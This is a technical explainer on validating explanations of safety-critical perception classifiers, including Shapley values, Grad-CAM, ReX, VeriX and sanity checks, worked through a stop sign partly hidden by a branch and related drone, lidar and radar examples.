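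A multirotor drone can break off its descent, climb and hover. If it has energy for five more minutes and needs four to fly home, it can wait one minute, which may be enough for a gust of dust to clear but not for a bank of fog. Its alternative landing site should therefore be usable without the classifier, such as a fenced pad that staff have checked and that the drone can find by satellite navigation. A fixed-wing drone has to circle while it waits. A parachute can reduce the force of an impact, but the drone then comes down wherever the wind carries it, possibly onto the people the classifier was supposed to find.

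## What each kind of explanation claims

Tests, proofs and monitors can show that a classifier detects signs and pedestrians in given conditions, but not which image features it uses to detect them. Developers use explanations to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but may not predict it on the road, such as the crosswalk stripes in the earlier example.

To serve as evidence, an explanation has to make a claim about the model that could turn out to be false. For example, an engineer can test the claim "If this part of the sign were grey, the classifier would miss it" by painting that part grey and running the classifier again. "The classifier focused on the sign" is too vague to test, because no observation would clearly contradict it.

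### A stop sign behind a branch

Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign at a junction. A branch covers the right-hand side, so only "STO" and the left edge of the red octagon are visible. An engineer divides the picture into three patches (letters, edge and branch) and can hide any patch by making it plain grey. A toy classifier gives these scores for "stop sign", and the car's software reports a sign if the score is at least 0.5:

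| Visible patches | Score | Sign reported? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Letters | 0.6 | Yes |
| Edge | 0.3 | No |
| Branch | 0 | No |
| Letters and edge | 0.9 | Yes |
| Letters and branch | 0.4 | No |
| Edge and branch | 0.1 | No |
| All three (the real photograph) | 0.8 | Yes |

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of the image by its contribution to the output, usually as a heatmap. The simplest method is occlusion, or hiding parts of the image. Cima and colleagues slide a rectangle in the image's average colour across a photograph of a helicopter and record how far the probability of "helicopter" falls at each position. In the stop-sign example, hiding the letters lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, so the letters contribute 0.7. The edge contributes 0.4 and the branch −0.1, because hiding the branch raises the score.

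These contributions add up to 1.0, although the whole photograph scores only 0.8. The mismatch arises because the patches interact. The edge matters more when the branch is there to cast doubt on the letters. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to divide winnings among cooperating players, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the patches could appear. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the patches in $S$ visible, and there are $n$ patches in all, the value of patch $i$ is

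$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With three patches there are six orders. In each one, the engineer starts from an all-grey image, reveals the patches one by one and notes how much each changes the score:

| Order of appearance | Letters add | Edge adds | Branch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, edge, branch | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Letters, branch, edge | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
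| Edge, letters, branch | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Edge, branch, letters | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Branch, letters, edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Branch, edge, letters | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.8, but each is an average calculated from all eight images, most of which the camera will never record. An engineer who subtracts the edge's 0.3 from 0.8 would expect a score of 0.5 without the edge, just enough to report the sign. The actual score is 0.4, so the car misses the sign. The Shapley values also depend on using grey to hide the patches, because hiding them with leaf green could change the scores.

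Exact calculation needs $2^n$ images, which is eight for three patches but over a million for twenty. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore estimates the values. Other methods replace the average over orders with a different calculation. LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the resulting scores. RISE gives each pixel the average score of the random masked images in which that pixel is visible. With all eight images weighted equally, the four methods give:

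| Patch | Occlusion | Shapley | Linear fit, as in LIME | Average when visible, as in RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.675 |
| Edge | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.525 |
| Branch | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.125 | 0.325 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The last column gives the branch a positive score, even though the branch counts against the sign, because some of the images that include the branch also include the letters. A reader who takes any positive score as support for the label would draw the wrong conclusion. The linear fit can also predict scores inaccurately. It predicts 0.75 for the full photograph, which scores 0.8.

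Grad-CAM needs no masking, but it does need access to the network's internal values. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes, it uses the gradients that flow from a label's score into the last convolutional layer. That layer produces feature maps $A^k$, each recording how strongly one learned feature is present at each position $(i,j)$. The method first averages, over all $Z$ positions, how much a small increase in the feature would change the score $y^c$ for label $c$. It then adds up the maps with these averages as weights and sets negative results to zero:

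$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Suppose one feature map responds to printed strokes, with values of 0.9 at the letters, 0.3 at the edge and 0 at the branch. Another responds to leaves, with values of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 at the same places. If the weights are 1 and −0.5, the weighted sums are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, and the method sets the negative sum to zero. The heatmap is then blank at the branch, as it would be if the branch had no effect.

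A companion paper with the same short title, *Grad-CAM* (2016), calls the weights a partial linearization of the network. The claim is therefore about how small changes to features affect the score, and it would be false if strengthening the features in a bright region did not raise the score. It gives little information about what happens when a branch hides half the sign. The map is also coarse. Many networks reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to 7 by 7 positions, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide, while the stop sign 80 metres away in the York example was about 9 pixels wide.

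Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels. It fades the photograph in from a blank baseline, adds up each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the sum by the pixel's total change. The scores, like Shapley values, depend on the choice of baseline.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Instead of scoring every patch, an engineer can look for a part of the image that is enough to produce the label. There are two versions of this claim, and they are easy to confuse. Let $x_S$ be the part $S$ of the image $x$ with its original content. The weaker claim is that the label survives when one chosen mask $g$, such as grey, fills the rest. The stronger claim is that it survives whatever content $r$ fills the rest:

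$$f(x_S, g) = f(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x_S, r) = f(x)\ \text{ for every } r.$$

In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do.

In the example, the letters alone are sufficient when every other patch is grey, with a score of 0.6. They are not sufficient for every possible content of the other patches, because the score falls to 0.4 when the branch is visible and the edge is not. The letters and edge together score 0.9 without the branch and 0.8 with it, so they are the minimal set for the stronger claim. This conclusion holds only because each patch has two possible contents, its own and grey. On a street, the stronger claim would also have to cover contents such as a red lorry or another sign behind the pole.

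ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present, finds sets of the weaker kind. It uses only the classifier's outputs and works as follows:

1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles, masks every combination of them and runs the classifier on each result.
2. It ranks the rectangles by responsibility. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a rectangle that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1, while one that belongs to a smallest sufficient set of five has 1/5.
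3. It cuts the responsible rectangles into four again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
4. It repeats the whole process from 20 random starting cuts by default and averages the results.
5. It starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The restored pixels are the explanation. They are sufficient, because ReX has run the classifier on them, but only approximately minimal, because finding a minimal set is computationally intractable for realistic networks. In the experiments, the sets covered 3% to 5% of the image on average, though those for one of the three networks were several times larger.

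The toy example shows how far such a set can differ from the Shapley values:

| Patch | Shapley value | Responsibility | Sufficient against grey | Sufficient whatever the rest contains | Sign lost if only this patch is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.6 | 1 | In the set | In the set | Yes |
| Edge | 0.3 | 0 | Not in the set | In the set | Yes |
| Branch | −0.1 | 0 | Not in the set | Not in the set | No |

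The edge has zero responsibility because no minimal set of the weaker kind includes it, yet the car misses the sign if only the edge turns grey. The set containing only the letters shows that the classifier recognises the sign when the rest of the image is grey. An engineer who concluded from this that the classifier needs only the letters in the original photograph would be wrong.

The same thing happens with real networks. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that was sufficient for "ladybug", but restoring 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the label to a kind of newt. They prove that requiring the set to be sufficient for all possible contents of the other pixels, rather than only for one mask, gives what logicians call an abductive explanation,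 which is the stronger claim above.

They also define necessary sets, whose removal changes the label, and complete sets, which are both sufficient and necessary. In the toy example the letters alone form a complete set, so even this stricter definition leaves out the edge. The label the network assigns after a complete set is removed can still be useful. When Kelly and Chockler masked the complete set for a colobus monkey, the network classified the image as a guenon, another monkey. If masking a stop sign's complete set changed the label to "give way", the car would at least slow down, but if the label became "background", it might not.

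A sufficient set can also have a very low score. One network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6 but gave the sufficient set only 0.04, which was still the highest score among its many labels. Reproducing the original confidence exactly took 82% of the image. A car that discards detections scoring below 0.5 would discard one that scored 0.04, so its developers should require the sufficient set to reach the car's threshold.

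Sufficient sets are not unique either. Chockler and colleagues use an image of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classifier to label the image "bus", but so is the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one. A sufficient set that leaves out the edge of a sign therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores edges. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also acknowledges that virtually every masked image ReX creates is out-of-distribution. For example, a car's camera will never record a lone tyre on a black background.

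### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a changed image that gets a different label. The usual procedure is to search for the smallest such change,

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the images. In the toy example the smallest change is to hide one patch, and either the letters or the edge will do. The output could be "if leaves had covered the left edge as well, the classifier would have missed the sign". An engineer can refute this by photographing the sign with leaves over the edge.

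If the search can change every pixel freely, it tends to find faint noise that nobody would notice. Developers therefore restrict it to realistic images, often with an image generator, but then the result depends partly on which images the generator can produce. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds its altered images from ReX's sufficient and complete sets. A counterfactual does not show how often the change will occur on real roads, so someone has to measure that separately by counting overgrown signs.

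### Concepts

A bright patch over the letters doesn't show whether the classifier relied on their shape or on the red behind them. According to Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, researchers proposed concept-based explanations because of this ambiguity. These explanations use ideas such as "striped" or "square-shaped".

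A method called TCAV could test the concept "octagonal". Engineers collect pictures of octagons and of random objects, run both through the network and record the values in one layer. They fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, toward the octagons, represents the concept. For each of, say, 100 stop-sign images, they check whether moving the layer's values slightly in that direction raises the score for "stop sign". If it does for 90 images, TCAV outputs 0.9.

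The claim fails if directions fitted to arbitrary groups of pictures give similar results. TCAV cannot identify concepts the engineers forgot to test. For example, if the network relies on the pole and nobody collected pictures of poles, a high score for "octagonal" will not reveal this.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how quantities affect one another, for example how leaf cover affects detection distance and how that distance affects braking. It consists of a graph with arrows and an equation for each quantity. Engineers choose the quantities and record many drives. An algorithm tests which quantities remain related after accounting for the others, and draws the arrows from the results. The engineers can then set one quantity by hand and compute the effect on the rest.

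Intervening on a variable differs from comparing records. Suppose overgrown signs are more common on country roads, where cars also drive faster. The average braking at overgrown signs, $E[Y \mid X = x]$, then mixes the effect of the leaves with that of speed. If somebody covered signs with leaves regardless of the road, the average braking would be $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, which isolates the effect of the leaves, provided the graph is right.

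In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) tested such a model at NVIDIA on one of the company's vision-language-action systems, using 1,996 driving clips. They altered the images in seven ways and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. Comparing altered with unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven, but the fitted causal model connected only brightness, darkness and random noise to the trajectory. Relaxing the statistical test added fog, but never rain, motion blur or a partly blocked sensor. A missing arrow in the model is therefore weak evidence that a branch across the view is harmless. The model also cannot show which pixels of the sign the classifier used unless somebody includes those pixels as quantities.

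Priyadershi and colleagues argue that SHAP can describe only associations, not causes. That is true of their own use, which ranked recorded features by how well they predicted the deviation. The claim seems too strong for the toy example, where the engineer hides patches and observes the effect. Given the grey mask, those Shapley values do describe causes of the classifier's score, though not what on the road caused the car to miss a sign.

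### Language traces

The reasons that models such as Alpamayo write out are also explanations. In the NVIDIA system that Priyadershi and colleagues tested, each written trace gives an action, a target and a reason, such as "stop, stop sign, sign partly visible at junction". The model produces these traces as part of its normal operation, so they require no extra work from the engineer. As with Alpamayo, a trace alone doesn't show whether the trajectory depended on the stated reason. In this example, the reason would be false if the car still stopped at the same point after someone edited the sign out of the images.

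In one of the NVIDIA clips, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when artificial brightening shifted its trajectory by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightening eighth, and the causal model identified a consequence of the problem instead of its origin. The trace didn't change, but the researchers had selected the clip from cases with an unchanged trace, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Across all 19,461 altered cases with a large deviation, some part of the trace changed in 48.4%.

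### One output or the whole model

The letters-only set explains one label in one photograph, whereas explanations of the whole model are meant to cover every input. A small decision tree serves as its own whole-model explanation, since anyone can follow its branches. A neural network's weights also describe it completely, but nobody can read millions of them.

Engineers therefore look for partial views of the model. One method starts from random noise and adjusts the image to maximise an internal value or a label's score, minus a penalty for unnatural pictures. Cima and colleagues tried this on an aircraft detector. The image for "helicopter" can expose an unwanted feature such as a brand logo, but different settings produce different images, and researchers tend to publish the ones easiest to interpret. A simpler method searches existing images for those that produce the highest value.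 Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious approach, tries to trace groups of neurons that carry out an identifiable computation.

Cima and colleagues also treat the development process, including the training data and the generalisation bound, as an explanation of the whole system. This explains why engineers expect a low error rate, but not which features produce it. The same team's detector once classified a traffic cone as a helicopter, probably because its training images showed a helicopter type whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast.

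### Engineers, investigators, pilots and drivers

The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the reader's time and expertise. A developer can spend a week comparing sufficient sets for thousands of signs. A regulator needs a summary and a way to check it, and an accident investigator needs everything about a few seconds of images. A pilot or driver has far less time and usually no training in machine learning.

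Computing time matters too. ReX takes about 6 seconds per image on a server. A car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, more than the 80 metres within which the York detector has to find the sign. Grad-CAM takes little longer than the classifier itself, so it could run on board, but a driver would still have to interpret a blurry coloured heat map while braking.

A stop-sign symbol on the dashboard is more useful to a driver. It shows only that the software has reported a sign, which the driver can check by looking up. If the branch hides the sign from the classifier and no symbol appears, a driver who has seen the sign knows to brake. An outline around another aircraft in the camera image helps a pilot in the same way. Neither display shows which features the classifier used, so a developer would learn little from either.

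### Lidar and radar

A lidar input is a list of points in space, so hiding part of it means deleting points instead of painting pixels grey. Deleting a sign's points is realistic if the sign stands against the sky, because without the sign the laser pulses would never return. If there is a wall behind the sign, those pulses would hit the wall, so deletion alone leaves an unrealistic hole. The engineer should then fill it with the points that the wall would have produced.

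Lidar can also make exact calculation easier. A scanner with a spacing of 0.1 degrees horizontally and 0.2 degrees vertically places about 48 points on a 75-centimetre sign at 40 metres, and about 12 at 80 metres. Twelve points have 4,096 combinations, few enough to run the classifier on all of them and compute each point's exact Shapley value. But with so few points, a branch that blocks one or two may change the minimal set completely.

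Grad-CAM works on lidar networks that first sort the points into a grid. Many of these networks use a grid seen from above, where a stop sign, its pole and an overhanging branch can share a cell, so highlighting that cell doesn't show which of them mattered. The sign's letters are mostly lost, because lidar measures distance and reflection strength but not colour. An explanation for "stop sign" therefore has to refer to the plate's shape, size, height or reflectivity.

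Radar data are harder for people to interpret. A common format is a grid of distance against closing speed. To a car travelling at 50 km/h, the sign, the pole, the branch and a parked van ahead all approach at about 50 km/h, so those at the same distance fall into the same cell. Measuring direction helps only if the radar can separate the objects. At 40 metres, a resolution of 2 degrees corresponds to 1.4 metres, which is wider than the sign. Setting a cell to zero makes the data unrealistic, because real radar data contain noise everywhere and a strong echo leaks into neighbouring cells. Filling the cell with typical noise is better. Better still, engineers can cut off the branch on a test track and record the scene again, which gives a counterfactual without masking.

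When a vehicle combines sensors, the same mathematics can divide the credit among them. The detector that combined cameras and lidar in the earlier weather tests scored 66.9 with both, 56.2 with lidar alone and zero with cameras alone. Assuming it also scores zero with neither, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{lidar}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(56.2 + 66.9) \approx 61.6, \qquad \phi_{\text{camera}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 10.7) \approx 5.4.$$

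The camera's 5.4 comes entirely from the case in which the lidar is also working.

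## How an explanation can be validated

An explanation can look convincing and still be false, so engineers have to test it before they cite it as evidence. The choice of test depends on whether they need to establish fidelity, plausibility, stability or usefulness.

### Fidelity, plausibility, stability and usefulness

An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes the model's computation. Its plausibility is how correct it looks to a person. An explanation is stable if it stays about the same when the image changes in ways that barely affect the classifier. It is useful if someone does a specified task better with it than without it.

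A very simple program can produce a map that is plausible but has no fidelity to the classifier. Suppose the program takes a photograph of a stop sign and colours red every pixel where the brightness changes sharply. The result is a red octagon with the letters inside. The program never runs the classifier, so it would draw the same octagon for a classifier that recognises stop signs by their poles, or for one that labels every image "background". An engineer who mistook the map for a heatmap would probably conclude that the classifier recognises the sign by its shape and lettering. The map is also stable, because a slightly different photograph has nearly the same outlines.

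If the classifier does rely on the pole, a faithful map highlights the pole and looks wrong, but this is the map the engineer most needs to see. An unstable map can also be faithful. If the classifier relies on different features from one frame to the next, a faithful map must change too, and the fault is in the classifier.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test that would catch the outline-drawing program. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of what it has learned should change when the weights do. In the paper's example, a model computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the explanation is its gradient, $(w_1, w_2)$. Replacing the weights with random numbers replaces the explanation as well. For a deep network the test works as follows:

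1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by the correlation between the two rankings of the pixels.

A companion test trains a network on randomly assigned labels, so it cannot learn anything meaningful about the objects. The network's explanation maps should therefore not highlight the parts that distinguish one object from another.

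According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the 2018 study fully passed both tests. The others produced very similar pictures whether or not the network had learned anything. One of them was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), its map looks much the same even after the whole network is randomized. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a map from another method still shows the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers have lost their trained weights.

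The same paper gives an example using maps that multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the network's weights are. A white "3" on a black background therefore remains visible in the map even when the network was trained on random labels. The multiplication is correct, but the outline comes from the input image and not from anything the network learned.

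Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be valid. A program that converted the weights into a random-looking pattern would pass, since its output would change whenever the weights did, but the pattern would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a network designed to show which patches of an image it uses. The maps change substantially, and the paper takes this as a sign that they show which patches the network really uses, which the test can't establish. The paper also reports more similarity between the old and new maps on one measure of correlation than on another, so the choice of measure can affect which methods pass.

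A faithful method can also fail the test if each image contains one object on a plain background. A trained network and a random one then have little else to respond to, so the maps of both may highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. With these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass. A developer who runs this test on a pedestrian classifier should therefore use street scenes with several objects, not cropped pictures of single people.

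### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test directly checks how a map ranks pixels. The engineer removes pixels from most to least important and records the classifier's score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should drop quickly. In the insertion test, the engineer starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Engineers usually summarize each test by the average height of its score curve.

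The stop sign behind a branch, with its three patches, is small enough to calculate. With scores $s_0$ to $s_3$ at the start and after each of the three steps, the average height is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + s_2 + \frac{s_3}{2}\right).$$

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, edge, branch | 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.63 |
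| Edge, letters, branch | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.27 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Branch, letters, edge | 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.53 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.27 |

The ranking from the Shapley values, in the top row, does best on both tests. But the tests depend only on the order of the values, so a map that gave the letters 0.6 and the edge 0.59 would get the same result as one that gave the letters 0.6 and the edge 0.3. An engineer would draw different conclusions from these two maps.

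More seriously, deletion creates images that no camera would record. When a grey rectangle replaces the letters, the score may drop because the letters mattered, or because the classifier was not trained on signs with grey rectangles. Engineers can partly separate these effects by greying out an equally large area elsewhere, or by repeating the test with a blur or a leaf texture instead of grey. Covering the letters on a real sign and photographing it again is slower but avoids the artificial image. Engineers can also retrain the classifier on masked images, but the retrained network is a different one and may have learned to use whatever the mask leaves visible.

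The choice of replacement can change the verdict completely. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, examined Anchors, a method that divides an image into segments and selects those that should almost guarantee the label. They took 100 images of traffic signs, kept the selected segments and overlaid them on other images from the same collection. An explanation passed only if the label survived every overlay:

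| Overlays per explanation | Traffic signs that passed | Handwritten digits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 85% |
| 100 | 23% | 52% |
| 500 | 16% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 37% |

The classifier labelled one "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The drop from 72% to 15% also shows that ten trials establish little. By the zero-failure calculation used for pedestrian encounters, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The overlays are also unnatural images, so some of these failures may never occur on a road.

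### Planting a known shortcut

Explanations are much easier to test when we know what the classifier relies on. To make this known, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one label. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. A network trained on these images tends to learn that the addition predicts the label.

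They then measured whether it had done so. For a shortcut $c$ that favours label $j$, the score is the probability that adding the shortcut to an image changes the label to $j$:

$$\Pr\big[f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big].$$

A network counted as faulty if this exceeded 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and as sound if it stayed below 0.1 for all of them. With both kinds of network available, the researchers could compare their explanations:

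| Situation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer knows the shortcut and has images that contain it | The faulty network's map against the shortcut's true location | Maps can reveal tags and stripes, but are less effective for blur |
| The engineer doesn't know the shortcut and has only ordinary images | The faulty network's map against the sound network's | No method could conclusively detect the fault |
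| The image contains the shortcut but the network ignores it | The sound network's map against the faulty network's | Maps can wrongly suggest that the network relies on the shortcut |

The tests covered four kinds of gradient-based map, TCAV's concept scores, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an output. The results suggest that an engineer could miss the pedestrian classifier's reliance on crosswalk stripes by inspecting maps only for images of people on pavements, which contain no stripes to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the label that the shortcut favours.

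An engineer who already suspects a shortcut can test for it more directly, without a map. The researchers identified the faulty networks by adding the tag and counting how many labels changed. The same test on a road classifier would show how often adding stripes creates a false pedestrian or removing them hides a real one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation, and notes that the field has no agreed method for this. The two papers need not contradict each other, because two maps can look alike to a person, or on a measure of visual similarity, and still differ in a way that a statistical program can detect. Both papers are from 2022, and Adebayo and colleagues tested a six-layer model and ResNet-50, an older design, so the results are weak evidence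 about the larger networks in today's vehicles.

A method that reveals a planted tag may still miss a real shortcut, such as low light or a wet road. A tag occupies one corner of the image, while these conditions affect nearly every pixel, much as the blur affected the whole background.

### The impossibility theorem

For some widely used methods, the difficulty is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small change to a pixel would change the score. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the contributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the score for the image $x$ and the average score for a set of baseline images $X$:

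$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

An explanation is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives every feature the contribution that feature would get alone.

Two assumptions remain. First, the pixel must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range that interests the engineer, as a black baseline usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

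An image with a single pixel shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and the baseline is 0. Any complete method must then give the pixel a contribution of $f(0.6) - f(0)$. Take three classifiers:

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.6 | Contribution | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rises until 0.5, then stays level | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B rises steadily | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
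| C falls to 0.5 halfway, then rises | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

A and B have the same contribution, but only B responds when the pixel gets slightly brighter. C responds as strongly as B, yet its contribution is zero. The contribution depends on the distant baseline, but the engineer wants to know what happens near the actual image.

Suppose now that an engineer uses only the contributions to decide whether a classifier responds to small changes in a pixel. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "yes" for a classifier that does respond, and specificity is the probability of correctly answering "no" for one that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable classifier. The theorem states that

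$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two values add up to 1 in both cases, and no rule based on the contributions can achieve a higher sum.

The theorem concerns the least favourable classifier, so a SHAP map may still be right about a particular one, but an engineer would need other evidence to know that. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. For classifiers drawn at random from a family of simple curves, the sign of the contribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time about the direction of a small change's effect.

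The paper also tests ten networks trained on each of three standard image collections, varying individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and LIME, although the theorem doesn't rule out success for them. The paper extends the theorem to groups of features, so it also applies to more natural questions about a street scene, such as the effect of changing a whole stop sign.

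Some methods do escape:

- For a linear model, most methods give the right answer.
- The plain gradient correctly identifies the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. A change of 10% was evidently too large for the image networks.
- Direct testing works if the score can't change too abruptly. The engineer tries many random changes and answers "yes" if any of them alters the score enough.

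Direct testing has a known error rate. Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ times the change in the pixel, the pixel varies by up to $\delta$, and a change in score of $\varepsilon$ matters. After $n$ trials the specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in brightness and a 1% change in score, five trials give a sensitivity of 92% for one pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% for ten pixels together takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even a distant stop sign covers about 80 pixels. Engineers therefore have to choose a few realistic changes, such as fading the paint or covering the letters, instead of trying all combinations of pixel values.

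*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups instead of individual features. In the stop-sign example, the letters and the edge would share one score, which would avoid dividing credit between interacting patches.

### VeriX and what it proves

VeriX finds pixels that are enough to fix the label and proves that small changes to the others cannot alter it. If $A$ is the set of pixels in the explanation, the proved claim is

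$$\text{if } x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all other } i, \text{ then } f(x') = f(x).$$

ReX's sufficient sets hold for one mask, whereas this claim holds for infinitely many contents of the remaining pixels, provided they stay within the bound $\epsilon$. Since VeriX doesn't divide the score into contributions, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it. It works as follows:

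1. It ranks the pixels by how much changing each one alone affects the score, and starts with the least influential.
2. It lets that pixel vary by up to $\epsilon$, along with all the pixels it has already released, and keeps the rest fixed. A verification program then tries to prove that the label can't change.
3. If the proof succeeds, VeriX releases the pixel. If the program finds an altered image with a different label, the pixel joins the explanation and VeriX stores the altered image as a counterfactual.
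4. It repeats this until it has dealt with every pixel.

The explanation is minimal in the sense that VeriX can't remove any single pixel from it, but processing the pixels in a different order may produce a smaller one. When Wu and colleagues processed the pixels of handwritten digits in random order, the explanations averaged 294 pixels instead of 181.

VeriX was tested on the ten most common traffic signs in a German collection, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and a small convolutional network with an accuracy of 93.8%. The explanations covered 357 of the 1,024 pixels on average and took about 14 minutes each to compute. The essential pixels were concentrated on the arrow for "keep right" and on the number for "50 mph". For "road work" and "no passing", they were in the white background around the dark shapes.

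The taxiing experiment used TaxiNet's camera images, cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. A network with 30 hidden neurons estimated the distance from the centre line, with an average error of 0.82 metres. Here the proof shows that the estimate can't change by more than a chosen amount. The explanations marked the centre line and a more distant line, but also an area of bare tarmac at the bottom of the image. The researchers suggest that the network has to detect both where the centre line is and whether it is absent from that area.

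Running times increase sharply with the complexity of the network. With a bound of 3%, the average times per image were:

| Images | Two layers of 10 neurons | Two layers of 30 neurons | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.7 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Taxiing | 1.9 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 11 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.6 hours |

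A faster but less thorough verifier could handle a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons, taking about 2.4 hours per image. The proofs remain valid, but the explanations may be larger than necessary because VeriX keeps every pixel whose relevance the verifier can't determine.

### What the bound leaves out

The traffic-sign explanations used a bound of 0.5% of the brightness range. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 that is 1.3 steps, so each released pixel in an ordinary camera image can change by at most one step. In the earlier example, light fog changed the brightness of a dark coat by 32 steps. The proof therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores the area around the sign.

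A VeriX explanation is meaningless without its bound, because raising the bound makes the explanation larger. For one handwritten "0", a bound of 1% leaves no explanation, because no change of that size can alter the label.

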